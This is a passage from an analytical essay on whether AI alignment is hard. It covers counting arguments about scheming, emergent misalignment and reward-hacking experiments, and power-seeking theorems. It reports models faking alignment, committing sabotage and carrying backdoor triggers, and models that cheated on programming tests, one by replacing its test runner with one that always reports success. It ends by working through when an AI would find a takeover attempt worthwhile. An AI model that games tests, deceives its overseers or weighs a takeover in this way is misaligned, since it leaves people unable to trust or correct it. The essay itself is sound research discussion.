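4. Nothing else about training strongly favours the few over the many.
5. So training will probably produce an AI that behaves well for instrumental reasons.

This kind of reasoning is called a *counting argument*. *Counting arguments in AI safety* gives the general pattern: if there are many more Xs than Ys, then without a strong reason to expect a Y, an X is much more likely. The fourth step supplies the claim that there is no such reason. Carlsmith leaves that step unstated, and his own conclusion is more tentative than the fifth step. He immediately adds that the best performers might be the AIs that do care about good behaviour, especially once they are sophisticated enough to understand what their developers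 are looking for. Developers might also search for inputs that reveal bad objectives, or learn to read an AI's objectives from its internal workings.

This version of the narrow-target claim suits the premise much better than a count of all possible goals. An AI that behaves well to gain influence will pass its tests, so it belongs with the 900 dangerous systems that get through, not the 90 that testing exposes. If goals that lead to this behavior are very common, they make a safe system hard to build and an attractive but dangerous one easy to build.

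But the inference ignores the AI that looks for green arrows. That AI has a goal that happened to match the intended one in training. It neither cares about good behaviour nor behaves well as a means to power. Even if only a few goals involve a sincere wish to behave well, many goals of this other kind would be good enough for practical PS-alignment.

When Carlsmith explains his 40 percent, however, he describes an AI pretending to be more aligned than it is as "a fairly specific behavior". The AI would have to care about what happens after training, stand to gain enough from deployment, and avoid detection. This makes deceptive good behaviour sound like a special case, whereas his earlier remark makes it sound like the default. Both remarks can be true, since a great many goals might meet these three conditions.

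### When the count and the bias disagree

The fourth step of the inference can matter far more than the numbers in the second and third. Suppose a thousand goals would each lead an AI to pass every test. Of these, 990 are *ulterior* goals, which make the AI behave well only as a means to something else, and ten are *sincere*. If training is equally likely to produce any of the thousand, the AI has a 99 percent chance of having an ulterior goal.

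Now suppose that training is *b* times as likely to produce any given sincere goal as any given ulterior goal. The probability of an ulterior goal is then 990 / (990 + 10*b*).

| Training's bias towards each sincere goal (*b*) | Probability of an ulterior goal |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 99% |
| 20 | 83% |
| 99 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 9% |

With a bias of 1,000, the AI is probably sincere even though ulterior goals outnumber sincere ones by 99 to 1. With a bias below 1, the AI is even less likely to be sincere than it would be based on the count alone. The bias might be that low if sincere goals were complicated and training favored simple ones.

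The count also depends on how finely one divides the goals. Each sincere goal might come in a thousand slight variants, such as caring about honesty in different senses. Counting every variant separately gives 10,000 sincere goals against 990 ulterior ones, and the probability of an ulterior goal falls to 9 percent even with no bias. Dividing the ulterior goals just as finely would raise it back to 99 percent, although the AI and its training would be the same in both cases.

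### The objection from overfitting

Carlsmith returned to counting arguments in *Scheming AIs* (2023), a report about AIs that pretend to be aligned during training so that they can gain power later. He distinguished a *strict* version from a *hazy* one. On the strict version, we should expect training to produce a schemer because most goals that earn a high reward are scheming goals. On the hazy version, there seem to be lots of ways for an AI to end up as a schemer, so the possibility deserves substantial weight unless there is further reason to think training won't select one. Carlsmith favoured the hazy version, though he admitted it was "not especially principled".

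Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, argue that both versions fail. They apply the same reasoning to *overfitting*, which happens when a neural network learns its training examples but does badly on new ones. There are vastly more ways to overfit than to generalise, because a network must answer new questions correctly to generalise but can give almost any answers if it overfits. By a counting argument, networks should therefore nearly always overfit.

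Their example is a network trained to add four-digit numbers using only 992 of the 100 million possible pairs. The number of ways to answer every possible question while getting those 992 right has more than 430 million digits. The share of these that would also get over half of the new sums right is too small for standard software to calculate. Yet the network learned to add. Larger networks, which can represent even more ways of going wrong, usually generalise better than small ones.

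Researchers have deliberately trained networks that fit their training data almost perfectly but do no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training doesn't produce such networks, so its results can't be a random sample of all the networks that do well on the training data.

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give every possible outcome equal probability when there is no reason to favour any of them. Its results depend on how one divides up the outcomes. A die is equally likely to land on each of its six faces, but not to come to rest at every possible angle, because it almost never balances on a corner. If one divides the outcomes into an event happening and not happening, the principle gives every event a 50 percent chance.

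Belrose and Pope reject one possible defence of the counting argument, that goals are more basic than behaviour and so it is reasonable to spread probability evenly over goals but not over answers to arithmetic problems. They think this defence depends on picturing an AI as an engine for achieving goals with a separate slot that could hold any goal, whereas training shapes the whole network at once for particular tasks. In their view, attributing a goal to an AI only describes a pattern in its behaviour. They conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1 percent or less.

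The addition example is strong evidence that training's bias can outweigh a counting argument, but much weaker evidence about whether that bias favors sincere or ulterior goals. Testing a network on new questions reveals overfitting, but it wouldn't reveal a schemer, whose goal gives it a reason to do well on anything that looks like a test.

### Replies to the objection

Carlsmith answered in a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay. In his example, Bob goes out to eat in a town with a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and one Indian one. Someone who knows nothing about Bob's tastes should think it quite likely that he ate Chinese food. The town also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and Bob went golfing last week. Counting the options would have given the wrong answer about his leisure, but that is hardly a reason to be confident that he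 didn't eat at a Chinese restaurant.

Carlsmith accepts that the same counting argument would have led people to take overfitting seriously before they knew how networks behave, and he thinks they would have been right to. He says he is happy to pay much less attention to counting if there is good evidence about what training favours, and evidence that it favours AIs that don't scheme would change his mind. The success of ordinary networks would count as such evidence only if critics could name a property that training favours and schemers lack. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but a schemer can have a very simple goal, though Carlsmith thinks this advantage matters less than the extra reasoning that scheming requires.

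He also argues that goals can help explain behaviour, not just summarise it. For example, he buys a ticket to New York because he wants to go there and can work out that a flight will take him. If an AI represents a goal and plans towards it in this way, the goal helps explain what the AI does.

Matthew Barnett, another commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay, agreed that the strict argument is very weak and thought the hazy one was still weak. But he considered "no evidence" an overstatement and 0.1 percent far too confident. He was more worried that developers might reward scheming by mistake. Another reader pointed out that researchers had spent years developing methods to prevent overfitting, so the first AIs capable of scheming might scheme by default, before anyone had learned how to train it out of them.

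Hubinger, who supplied the maze example, objected that the essay makes a subtle but basic mathematical mistake in its treatment of counting and simplicity. The choice of what to count affects the overfitting example. Belrose and Pope count possible sets of answers, but training adjusts the numbers inside a network, and many settings of those numbers can produce the same answers. If far more settings lead to correct addition than to any one set of wrong answers, counting settings could make generalisation look much more likely than their count does.

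*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes the same demand for evidence about training in its criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. It objects that their case for expecting alien preferences relies on an analogy with evolution and isn't based on evidence.

The hazy counting argument seems good enough to make scheming worth worrying about, and Carlsmith claims little more for it. The premise that alignment is *much* harder needs stronger support, because it implies a large imbalance between safe systems and dangerous ones that are attractive to deploy. Counting can't establish that imbalance without a view about what training favours, and experiments on trained models are a better source for that view.

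### Reasons that don't depend on a narrow target

Carlsmith also lists difficulties that would remain even if the target were fairly wide. One is that developers don't understand the systems they build. Engineers design a bridge part by part from physical principles, so they can predict how it will behave in a wide range of conditions. Developers of current AI choose the architecture and the training process, then experiment on the result to find out what it can do. Research on the inner workings of networks may help, but companies can train and sell larger models without waiting for it. Even a good understanding of how a network works might not be enough to predict the behavior of an agent that considers options no human would think of.

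This lack of understanding makes it harder to aim at a safe goal and easier to overlook a dangerous one. But if nearly all goals were safe, developers might keep building safe systems without knowing how. The lack of understanding therefore supports the premise only if there is also a fair chance that something is wrong with the system, whether because the target is narrow or because developers aim poorly.

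An AI with bad objectives might also work against its testers. Planes and nuclear plants can be dangerous, but they never try to look safer than they are. Carlsmith cites a simulation by the computer scientist Charles Ofria, who wanted to stop digital organisms from replicating too fast. Ofria put each mutant in an isolated test environment and deleted it if it replicated faster than its parent. The organisms evolved to recognise the test environment and stop replicating there. When he randomised the test inputs to make them harder to recognise, the organisms evolved to replicate faster only some of the time, so some still passed the test.

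This could happen even if few possible organisms were cheats, because Ofria's test removed the fast replicators it could detect and left those it couldn't. Developers who discard every AI that visibly misbehaves and keep training until one passes risk doing the same. Deceptive systems could then make up a large share of the dangerous ones that reach the market, even if they were rare at first.

High stakes make it harder to learn from mistakes. Planes and rockets became safer after many crashes and explosions, each of which did limited damage. Carlsmith thinks a power-seeking AI would be more like an engineered virus that could kill almost everyone if it escaped, because the AI might also spread and become harder to stop. A building that stored such a virus should be able to survive a nuclear attack, which we don't require of bridges. He finds little comfort in the safety records of high-security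 biological laboratories and nuclear facilities. If developers can't risk many failures, they have to make an AI very reliable before they have much experience of how it fails. That makes a safe system harder to build without making a dangerous one less tempting.

People may also deploy an AI whose faults they know or suspect. Carlsmith expects regulation, liability and fear of personal harm to discourage this. But he also expects some decision-makers to overestimate their control over a very profitable system, and less cautious ones to take the risk knowingly. The more risk decision-makers will accept, the easier it is to build a dangerous system that somebody wants to deploy.

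## What do trained models show about how easily the target is missed?

In 2025 and 2026, several groups of researchers changed one thing in a language model's training to see what else changed with it. Their results are mainly evidence about aim, and bear much less directly on how many goals are acceptable or how much harm slightly wrong values would do.

### Insecure code and broad misbehaviour

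Betley, Warncke and colleagues describe the best-known experiment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. The examples were 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security hole, without any warning about it.

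The new model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time. But it also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming, which Betley and colleagues call *emergent misalignment*. It asserted that AI should enslave humans, and it suggested a hitman to a user who was fed up with their husband. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. With the more recent GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50 percent.

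Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model responds to the apparent intent behind the code. They also got the effect by fine-tuning on sequences of numbers generated by a model that had been told to be evil. The sequences often included numbers like 666 and 911. A model without any training as an assistant was susceptible too, so safety training can't be the sole cause.

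The experiment shows that a developer can aim for a small change and get a large one. A company that fine-tunes a model to test its own security could make this mistake. The experiment is weaker evidence for value fragility, which concerns slightly wrong values pursued to an extreme. A model that recommends murder is more than slightly wrong, and Betley and colleagues describe its misbehaviour as diffuse rather than directed at a goal.

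Such a model would also do little to support the premise on alignment difficulty, since few companies would want to deploy it. In a more relevant variant of the experiment, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning can also produce a model that misbehaves only when the user's message contains a trigger, such as a specific word. A tester who never typed the trigger would see nothing wrong.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the model. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight openly available models on thirteen datasets and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On their scale, 0 means fine-tuning made no difference and 1 means the model became as bad as it could be. Model averages ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for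 Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relationship to model size. Qwen3.8-27B may have scored near zero because the fine-tuning method left much of its unusual architecture untouched. Domingues and colleagues trained each model on each dataset only once, so they can't tell how much the results would vary between runs.

### A fragile target or a few wide clusters

Emergent misalignment can be read as evidence that good behaviour is easily lost. If acceptable goals are a small region surrounded by bad ones, almost any change to a model's goals will move it out of that region. On this reading, training on a few thousand lines of bad code did so much damage because even a small change to the model's goals was enough to make them bad.

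On the other reading, good and bad conduct form a few wide clusters, and training could move a model from one to another. Before a model becomes an assistant, it learns to predict text by and about all sorts of people, so it can imitate many characters. Someone who hides security holes in other people's code is probably malicious in other ways too, so training a model to write such code might make it act like a malicious character in general.

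These readings lead to different predictions. If bad goals surround a small target, different kinds of bad training should produce models that are bad in many unrelated ways, and correcting them should take great precision. If goals fall into only a few clusters, different kinds of bad training should produce similar models, and fairly crude training should be able to correct them.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found considerable evidence for clusters. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate features, many of which people can interpret. One feature, which responds strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters, was active in every emergently misaligned model they examined. When they amplified this "toxic persona" feature in the ordinary GPT-4o, the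 model began to misbehave, and when they suppressed it in the misaligned models, those models misbehaved less.

They also produced emergent misalignment through reinforcement learning, in which a model receives only a score for each answer. A score contains far less information than a written example, so they concluded that broad misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

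Later work provides similar evidence. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied four openly available models. Amplifying single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and the researchers could also return misaligned models almost to normal. They searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the relevant internal pattern was present before any harmful fine-tuning, which suggests that the fine-tuning uses a pattern the model already has.

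Misaligned models can also be easy to correct. Wang and colleagues took a model that had learned to write insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. Fewer than 150 examples reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent. Fine-tuning on correct health advice, which is unrelated to programming, reduced the rate to 0.5 percent.

The speed of such recoveries may be misleading. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports similarly rapid recoveries but traces them largely to differences in the length of the answers used for training. With those differences removed, training could still make the models misaligned and then aligned again several times over, but a few good examples were no longer enough to undo the misalignment.

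There also seems to be more than one bad cluster. Wang and colleagues identified ten features that strongly affected misalignment, several of them related to sarcasm or fiction. Amplifying the toxic persona feature led to more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, whereas amplifying one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Domingues and colleagues found that scores on Betley's eight questions had a correlation of 0.84 with the total amount of misbehaviour, but models with identical scores often misbehaved in different ways.

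*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) offers the rival explanation that harmful fine-tuning damages a model's ability to keep its characters apart. The paper proposes an experiment that would help to decide between this explanation and the one in which the model simply moves to a bad character. Researchers would fine-tune a model on harmful examples while also training it to answer questionnaires as before when it plays its other characters. If the assistant still became malicious while the other characters remained distinct, a collapse would not be necessary to explain the change.

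On balance, the evidence favours a picture in which trained models' goals fall into a few overlapping clusters over one in which a tiny target is surrounded by unrelated failures. This weakens any argument that treats all possible goals as equally likely. Training seems to draw on the characters in human writing, many of them decent and others villains, instead of producing goals at random.

But even if the clusters are wide, training can still land in the wrong one. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a model became mildly misaligned when 75 percent of its programming examples were insecure, and for health advice 25 percent of bad examples was enough. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues varied the training schedule in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) to see whether a model could learn a narrow bad task just as well while behaving better elsewhere, and found no strong examples of this.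 These experiments also used only brief training on models that had already learned from human text. Much longer reinforcement learning might give an AI goals unlike any human character's.

### When models learn to cheat

Companies rarely train a model on bad answers deliberately, but they often reward a proxy for the intended task. *Reward hacking* means satisfying the proxy without doing the task, as the AI in the boat race did. Programming provides many opportunities for this, because a model rewarded for passing tests can sometimes interfere with the tests instead of solving the problem.

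In 2025 MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether this kind of cheating leads to other misbehavior. They taught models about some possible cheats, through prompts or synthetic documents such as invented news articles, and then trained them on programming tasks from Anthropic's real training process. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests. According to Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, this included sabotage, cooperating with malicious people, and pretending to be aligned.

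Anthropic found three countermeasures that worked: preventing the cheating, adding more varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in that setting. That last result fits Betley's finding that training on insecure code does little harm when the user has asked for such code. In both cases the model learns the same behaviour without the suggestion that it is doing something wrong.

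Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, tried to reproduce the result at the UK AI Security Institute. They trained four openly available models, two from Olmo 3 and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS, on programming tasks with three known loopholes. In one version, the prompt described the loopholes and asked the model not to use them, but all four models learned to use them under most training settings. In another, the models learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 synthetic documents, and only the Olmo models went on to cheat.

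The misalignment that followed cheating varied by test and by run. In the runs that used documents and in which the model learned to cheat, its average rate of misalignment across six tests was between 5.7 and 12.8 percent. Much of this came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague. One run of the smaller Olmo model failed that test 65 percent of the time, and a second run with a different random seed failed it 39 percent of the time. The documents also made two of the models more misaligned before they learned to cheat, so the cheating may not have been the only cause.

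Yudelson and Ivanov then removed the documents and the hints. They trained Kimi K2.5 and the larger GPT-OSS model on a wide range of programming tasks, and both models discovered cheats on their own. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and it learned to replace a program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. But neither model became noticeably more misaligned in other ways, even when the prompt described cheating as evil and the training rewarded it anyway.

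| Experiment | Models | How models learned of the cheats | Misalignment beyond cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's own | Prompts or synthetic documents | Strong and consistent |
| Golechha and colleagues | Olmo 3, GPT-OSS | Prompts, synthetic documents or both | Inconsistent, with averages up to about 15 percent |
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS | Discovered them in training | Almost none |

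The models in the last row can become broadly misaligned, as Yudelson and Ivanov showed by fine-tuning both on bad examples. Yudelson and Ivanov suggest that documents about reward hacking may encourage a model to see it as a single trait of a malicious character, whereas learning many different cheats might give a model a set of separate tricks. They can't rule out a simpler explanation, that their training was too weak or too limited to programming.

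All three experiments are clear evidence that training can miss its intended goal. The developers asked for working code, and the models learned to make the code look as if it worked. It is much less clear whether such an error ruins the rest of a model's behavior. Yudelson and Ivanov's models missed the intended goal but otherwise behaved much as before, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that any small error in training leads to general malice.

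A model like theirs could also be more relevant to Carlsmith's premise than one that praises dictators. It would be attractive to deploy because customers would see a polite assistant whose code passes the tests, and might not discover for some time that the code didn't work. However, cheating on programming tests is still far from seeking power.

### Correcting failures that researchers can measure

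If training can accidentally make models worse, deliberate training might improve them. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) picked ten failures, including deception, sycophancy, reward hacking and a simple form of power-seeking, and assigned a team of five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to mitigate each one.

Each agent proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour, and used the score to decide what to try next. The score combined three to five public benchmarks for the failure being studied. An agent could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model, and a method failed if it made the small model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. Chen and colleagues kept one more benchmark secret to see whether any improvement carried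 over to it.

It did for all ten failures. The best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they nearly always reduced the failure in conversations with Petri, an automated tool designed to provoke bad behaviour. According to Anthropic, the agents closed 85 percent of the gap between the original model's score on deception and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20 percent. The comparison is biased in the agents' favour, because the human researchers could not test and revise their ideas. Other failures were harder to correct. In two runs on sycophancy, the full system closed only 23 and 29 percent of the gap.

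Chen and colleagues also tried a more realistic case. Claude Sonnet 5 chose about 2,400 training examples for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After training on those examples, the early version scored 65 percent on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72 percent for the released model.

These results suggest that developers can bring a model closer to the target with fairly little effort once they know what they are trying to correct and can measure it well. When the agents worked with only one benchmark for a failure, the improvement did not carry over to other tests. Apparently a model could score better on a single benchmark without improving in general, and using several different benchmarks made this harder.

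The standard of success was much lower than practical PS-alignment, however, since a model that closes most of a gap can still fail. The model in the power-seeking tests had three billion parameters and was far too weak to be an APS system. Chen and colleagues also didn't check whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, and their method can't correct a failure that nobody has a test for.

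*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) explains that this last limit matters because much alignment research involves judgements that are hard to check. An AI doing this research could produce a convincing argument that the next system is safe, with errors that neither people nor other AIs notice, even if it isn't trying to sabotage the work. In Chen's study, a monitor found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. None of those 39 attempts produced a method that Chen and colleagues reported as a success.

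### Why good behaviour doesn't reveal the goal behind it

If one of the corrected models no longer deceived anyone in any test, its score would not show whether it cared about honesty, avoided deception only on the kinds of questions where training had punished it, or expected someone to be checking.

Existing tests can miss changes even in models that are not trying to hide anything. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5 percent of the training examples were bad, although the model still scored zero for misalignment. Domingues and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on insecure code still scored zero on Betley's questions but gave discriminatory answers more often than before. They also cite work by Dubiński and others in which attempts to remove emergent misalignment only hid it. The models passed the standard tests but still misbehaved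 when a prompt contained the right trigger.

To find out which goal a model has, researchers need a situation in which the candidate goals lead to different behaviour. Yudelson and Ivanov tried this with their cheating models. The models cheated mostly in tasks that resembled their training, whereas a general goal of getting reward should have led them to cheat more wherever cheating increased their reward. In one new environment, a model could search the computer's files for the program that calculated its reward. It seldom searched, but it exploited the program the few times it found it. Yudelson and Ivanov concluded that the model had learned a collection of tricks and perhaps a mild inclination to use them. Poor exploration skills could also explain part of the result.

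This method works less well on an AI that can recognise a test and choose to behave as its testers hope. Researchers would need evidence that doesn't depend on its cooperation, such as internal features they can amplify or suppress. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they had an easy case. They already knew what kind of misbehaviour to look for, could easily provoke it, and could compare the model with a copy from just before a brief period of training.

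A blind trial would be more convincing. One team would train a set of capable models, some with a hidden goal, until all of them passed the same behavioural tests. A second team would examine the models' internal workings, identify which ones had a hidden goal, and predict the new situations in which each of those would misbehave. If such predictions were reliably correct for many kinds of goals, finding no hidden goal with the same method would be evidence that a well-behaved model did not have one. It would still be uncertain whether goals that arise by accident in training look the same inside a network as goals that researchers put there.

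## Would an AI whose goals are slightly wrong seek power?

An AI can have flawed goals without seeking power. For example, an AI that runs an electric grid might neglect town B but never do anything worse than redirect electricity. Carlsmith connects flawed goals to danger through instrumental convergence, the hypothesis that a strategically aware planner with problematic objectives will, by default, also be less than fully PS-aligned.

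If the hypothesis is true, far fewer goals are safe. Fully PS-aligned systems could otherwise include many planners that do their jobs badly or unfairly but never seek more influence. The hypothesis excludes most of these planners, which brings the set of fully PS-aligned goals closer to the much smaller set of fully aligned ones.

But Carlsmith's premises are about the inputs that systems actually meet, so they need more than this.

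### Why power is useful, and when it might not matter

Power can be thought of as having more options, which help with almost any objective. An agent that prefers some outcomes to others is more likely to have a good one within reach if it has many to choose from. Following Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, Carlsmith expects such agents to want to stay in existence, keep their present goals, improve their thinking, develop technology and acquire resources.

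Carlsmith gives an example from OpenAI, which trained two teams of simple AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to barricade themselves in with the blocks. The seekers then learned to get over the barricades with a ramp, and the hiders learned to lock the ramp away before the seekers could reach it. Nobody had rewarded either team for controlling objects, but nobody had tried to discourage it either, and it is unclear how much these AIs were planning at all.

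Carlsmith treats the hypothesis as an empirical claim that may fail for two kinds of planner, both illustrated by the grid AI: those that never consider seeking power, and those that rate it too low to choose it. The first kind may sound plausible, since people seldom consider murder, perhaps because their upbringing has taught them not to. Carlsmith replies that murder rarely serves anyone's aims, given what most people value and how the law works, so people lose little by never thinking about it. He expects that a sociopath in a lawless place would think about it more often. An AI that could achieve its goals better by seizing power would be more like the sociopath.

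Carlsmith thought in 2021 that creating planners that rate power-seeking too low to choose it would be about as hard as giving an AI good objectives in general. He later argued that an AI can follow rules about its own actions, such as a rule against lying, which suggests that creating such planners may be easier than he first thought.

One objection to the hypothesis is that most people plan ahead and understand power, yet don't try to rule the world. Carlsmith answers that this depends a lot on their circumstances. Hardly anyone devotes their life to founding a billion-dollar company, because the odds are so poor, but most people would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. Another objection is that humans want power because evolution favoured those who sought it, and AIs will not share that history. This doesn't address the argument if the argument is about how useful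 power is, rather than about human nature. But Carlsmith takes seriously a stronger version of the objection, which is that developers can try to produce AIs that don't seek power, and may not find it very hard, whereas nobody was trying to produce such humans when we evolved.

Carlsmith also says this part of his argument is one of the places where his abstractions are most likely to mislead. Predicting that an AI will seek power means assuming that it plans consistently and that its model of the world includes the opportunity to gain power. It is easy to argue that useful AIs will "plan" in some loose sense and then draw conclusions that hold only for AIs that plan in a much stricter sense.

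### What the mathematics can and can't predict

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives a partial defence of the idea that power is useful for most goals. To see what one could predict about an agent without knowing what it wanted, he imagines an agent whose goals are drawn at random, by a process that favours no outcome over any other. The agent always chooses the option with the highest expected value by those goals. In any position, it can choose among *lotteries*, each of which assigns a probability to each possible outcome. A position with a wider range of lotteries gives the agent more power.

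Tarsney proves that if one position offers every lottery that another offers, plus some extra ones, a random agent is more likely to choose it. A rail pass for all of Britain has the same advantage over a pass for Scotland. It can't be worse, and it is better for anyone who wants to visit Cardiff, though it makes no difference to a traveller who only wants to see Inverness.

Tarsney gets a stronger result for a position that expands the range of outcomes the agent can reach in every direction, as extra money might. Any agent that prefers some outcomes to others will choose that position, and will accept a small enough risk of something bad to reach it.

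The philosopher Dmitri Gallow objects that one can define power so that its usefulness is trivial, for instance as the ability to pursue one's ends without sacrificing anything. Tarsney grants that his results are fairly elementary, but he doesn't think they are empty. They predict that agents will take risks to gain power, and they help explain why survival is useful. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could usually have had that lottery by surviving and doing nothing.

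The greater difficulty is that real choices nearly always involve trade-offs, where the results often predict nothing. Imagine two games with the same four prizes. In one, the player crosses off a prize and receives one of the other three at random. In the other, she names a prize and gets it half the time, with a one-in-six chance of each of the others. A player who likes three of the prizes and hates the fourth should choose the crossing-off game, because she is certain to get something she likes. A player who cares about only one prize should choose the naming game, because it raises her chance from a third to a half. Unless we know something about a player's tastes, we can't say which game she is more likely to choose. Tarsney uses a general version of this example to prove that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what a random agent will prefer.

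This matters less if an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney expects such a chance to tempt most agents, unless they already expect a very good outcome without it or would have to sacrifice a lot to get it. If future AIs instead live among many powerful rivals, where seeking power is dangerous and rules out a quiet life, he thinks the general usefulness of power may not help us much in predicting what they will do.

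However, a slightly wrong goal is close to the one the developers intended, so it isn't random. Tarsney does not claim that real AIs will have anything like random goals, and he allows that they might predictably dislike seeking power. His result about positions that are better in every direction doesn't depend on random goals, so it applies equally to an AI with perfect values. It therefore can't explain why a small error in an AI's goals would be more dangerous than no error.

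Thorstad criticises an earlier, more specific theorem by the AI researcher Alexander Turner and colleagues. They modelled an agent that moves between states and earns a reward in each. The agent can't leave the shutdown state, so entering it means giving up all other options. Turner and colleagues proved that, in this sort of model, avoiding shutdown tends to be the better choice for most ways of assigning the same set of rewards to the states.

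Thorstad replies by adding a place called Dreamland. An agent that enters Dreamland can never leave, but it can move freely among a huge number of harmless states, doing something like counting sheep in each. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents will tend to go there. Developers could then make AIs harmless by telling them about it. If one answers that a sensible agent would see these states as much the same, then the number of states an option leads to is a poor guide to how attractive it is. Counting arguments about training have a similar weakness.

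Thorstad also doubts that counting the ways an agent's values could have been worse shows how likely they were to be worse. For example, he would rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. If blackmail and murder are added to his options, most ways of shuffling his values would favour a crime, but adding them doesn't make it any more likely that he would have become a criminal.

### From useful to catastrophic

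An AI might not pursue power even if power would help it achieve a goal. Thorstad would find the money from a bank robbery useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An AI that did pursue some power might want far less than it would need to disempower humanity. Most people want a salary, but very few want to rule the world, partly because the prospect doesn't appeal to them. Thorstad reports that Gallow doubts that even an agent that likes to keep its options open would gain by disempowering humans, since it would lose the options that come from dealing with other agents.

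Thorstad concludes that slight misalignment, such as overvaluing green tea a little, is not enough to make an AI seek power. The AI would have to care far too little about humanity's disempowerment, or value something else so highly that a feasible amount of it would outweigh the harm.

Thorstad is sceptical that developers will deploy AIs with such serious flaws. In a scenario by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a superintelligent AI that has to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test more treatments. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer with this goal, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

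That answer is good evidence that such a model understands the instruction better than Russell's AI seems to, but weak evidence about what the model would do with real power. An AI that cared only about bananas could give the same answer if it expected to get bananas for doing so. But this reply doesn't refute Thorstad's main point. An AI with roughly decent values would have scruples, as he does about robbing banks, and its interest in power would have to overcome them.

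### When would an attempt be worth it?

In his 2024 notes on value fragility, Carlsmith lists five things that affect whether an AI has reason to attempt a takeover:

- the best benign option, or how good the future will be, by the AI's own values, if it makes no attempt
- its ambition, or how good it expects the future to be once it has taken over
- its inhibitions, or how much it dislikes what it would have to do on the way, such as lying to people or killing them
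- its chance of success
- its aversion to failure, or how bad it would find a world in which it had tried and failed

Thorstad's reluctance to rob a bank is mostly a matter of inhibition. If we set inhibitions to zero for the moment, the rest of the list leads to a simple calculation. Let T be the value to the AI of a successful takeover, F the value of a failed one, and B the value of the best benign option. If the chance of success is *p*, an attempt is worth *p*T + (1 − *p*)F on average. As long as the AI prefers success to failure, an attempt is worth more than the benign option when

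*p* > (B − F) / (T − F)

With T at 1 and F at 0, the required chance of success is B. An AI that expects 99 percent of the best possible value from a future under human control (B = 0.99) should attempt a takeover only if its chance of success is above 99 percent. If it expects only 10 percent (B = 0.10), any chance above 10 percent is enough. The last column below shows what happens if failure is much worse for the AI, perhaps because people would delete it and undo everything it had achieved.

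| Value of the best benign option (B) | Required chance of success if F = 0 | Required chance of success if F = −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99% | 99.5% |
| 0.90 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 75% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 55% |

A good benign option discourages an AI from trying to gain power unless its odds of success are very high. Making failure more painful adds little deterrence when the benign option is already good, but a lot when it is poor.

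Suppose an AI's takeover attempt has a 99.9 percent chance of success. With F at 0, the attempt is worth 0.999 to the AI, slightly more than a benign option worth 0.99. Carlsmith uses a similar example to argue that value fragility isn't needed in such cases. The AI could be almost completely satisfied with a world under human control and still gain something by taking over.

The gain in this example is only 0.009, so even the slightest reluctance to lie or break the law would cancel it. Carlsmith answers that an AI with a great many easy routes to power could probably find one it didn't object to. An AI with perfect values could also find such a route, unless its values ruled out almost any kind of takeover, perhaps out of concern for fairness or pluralism.

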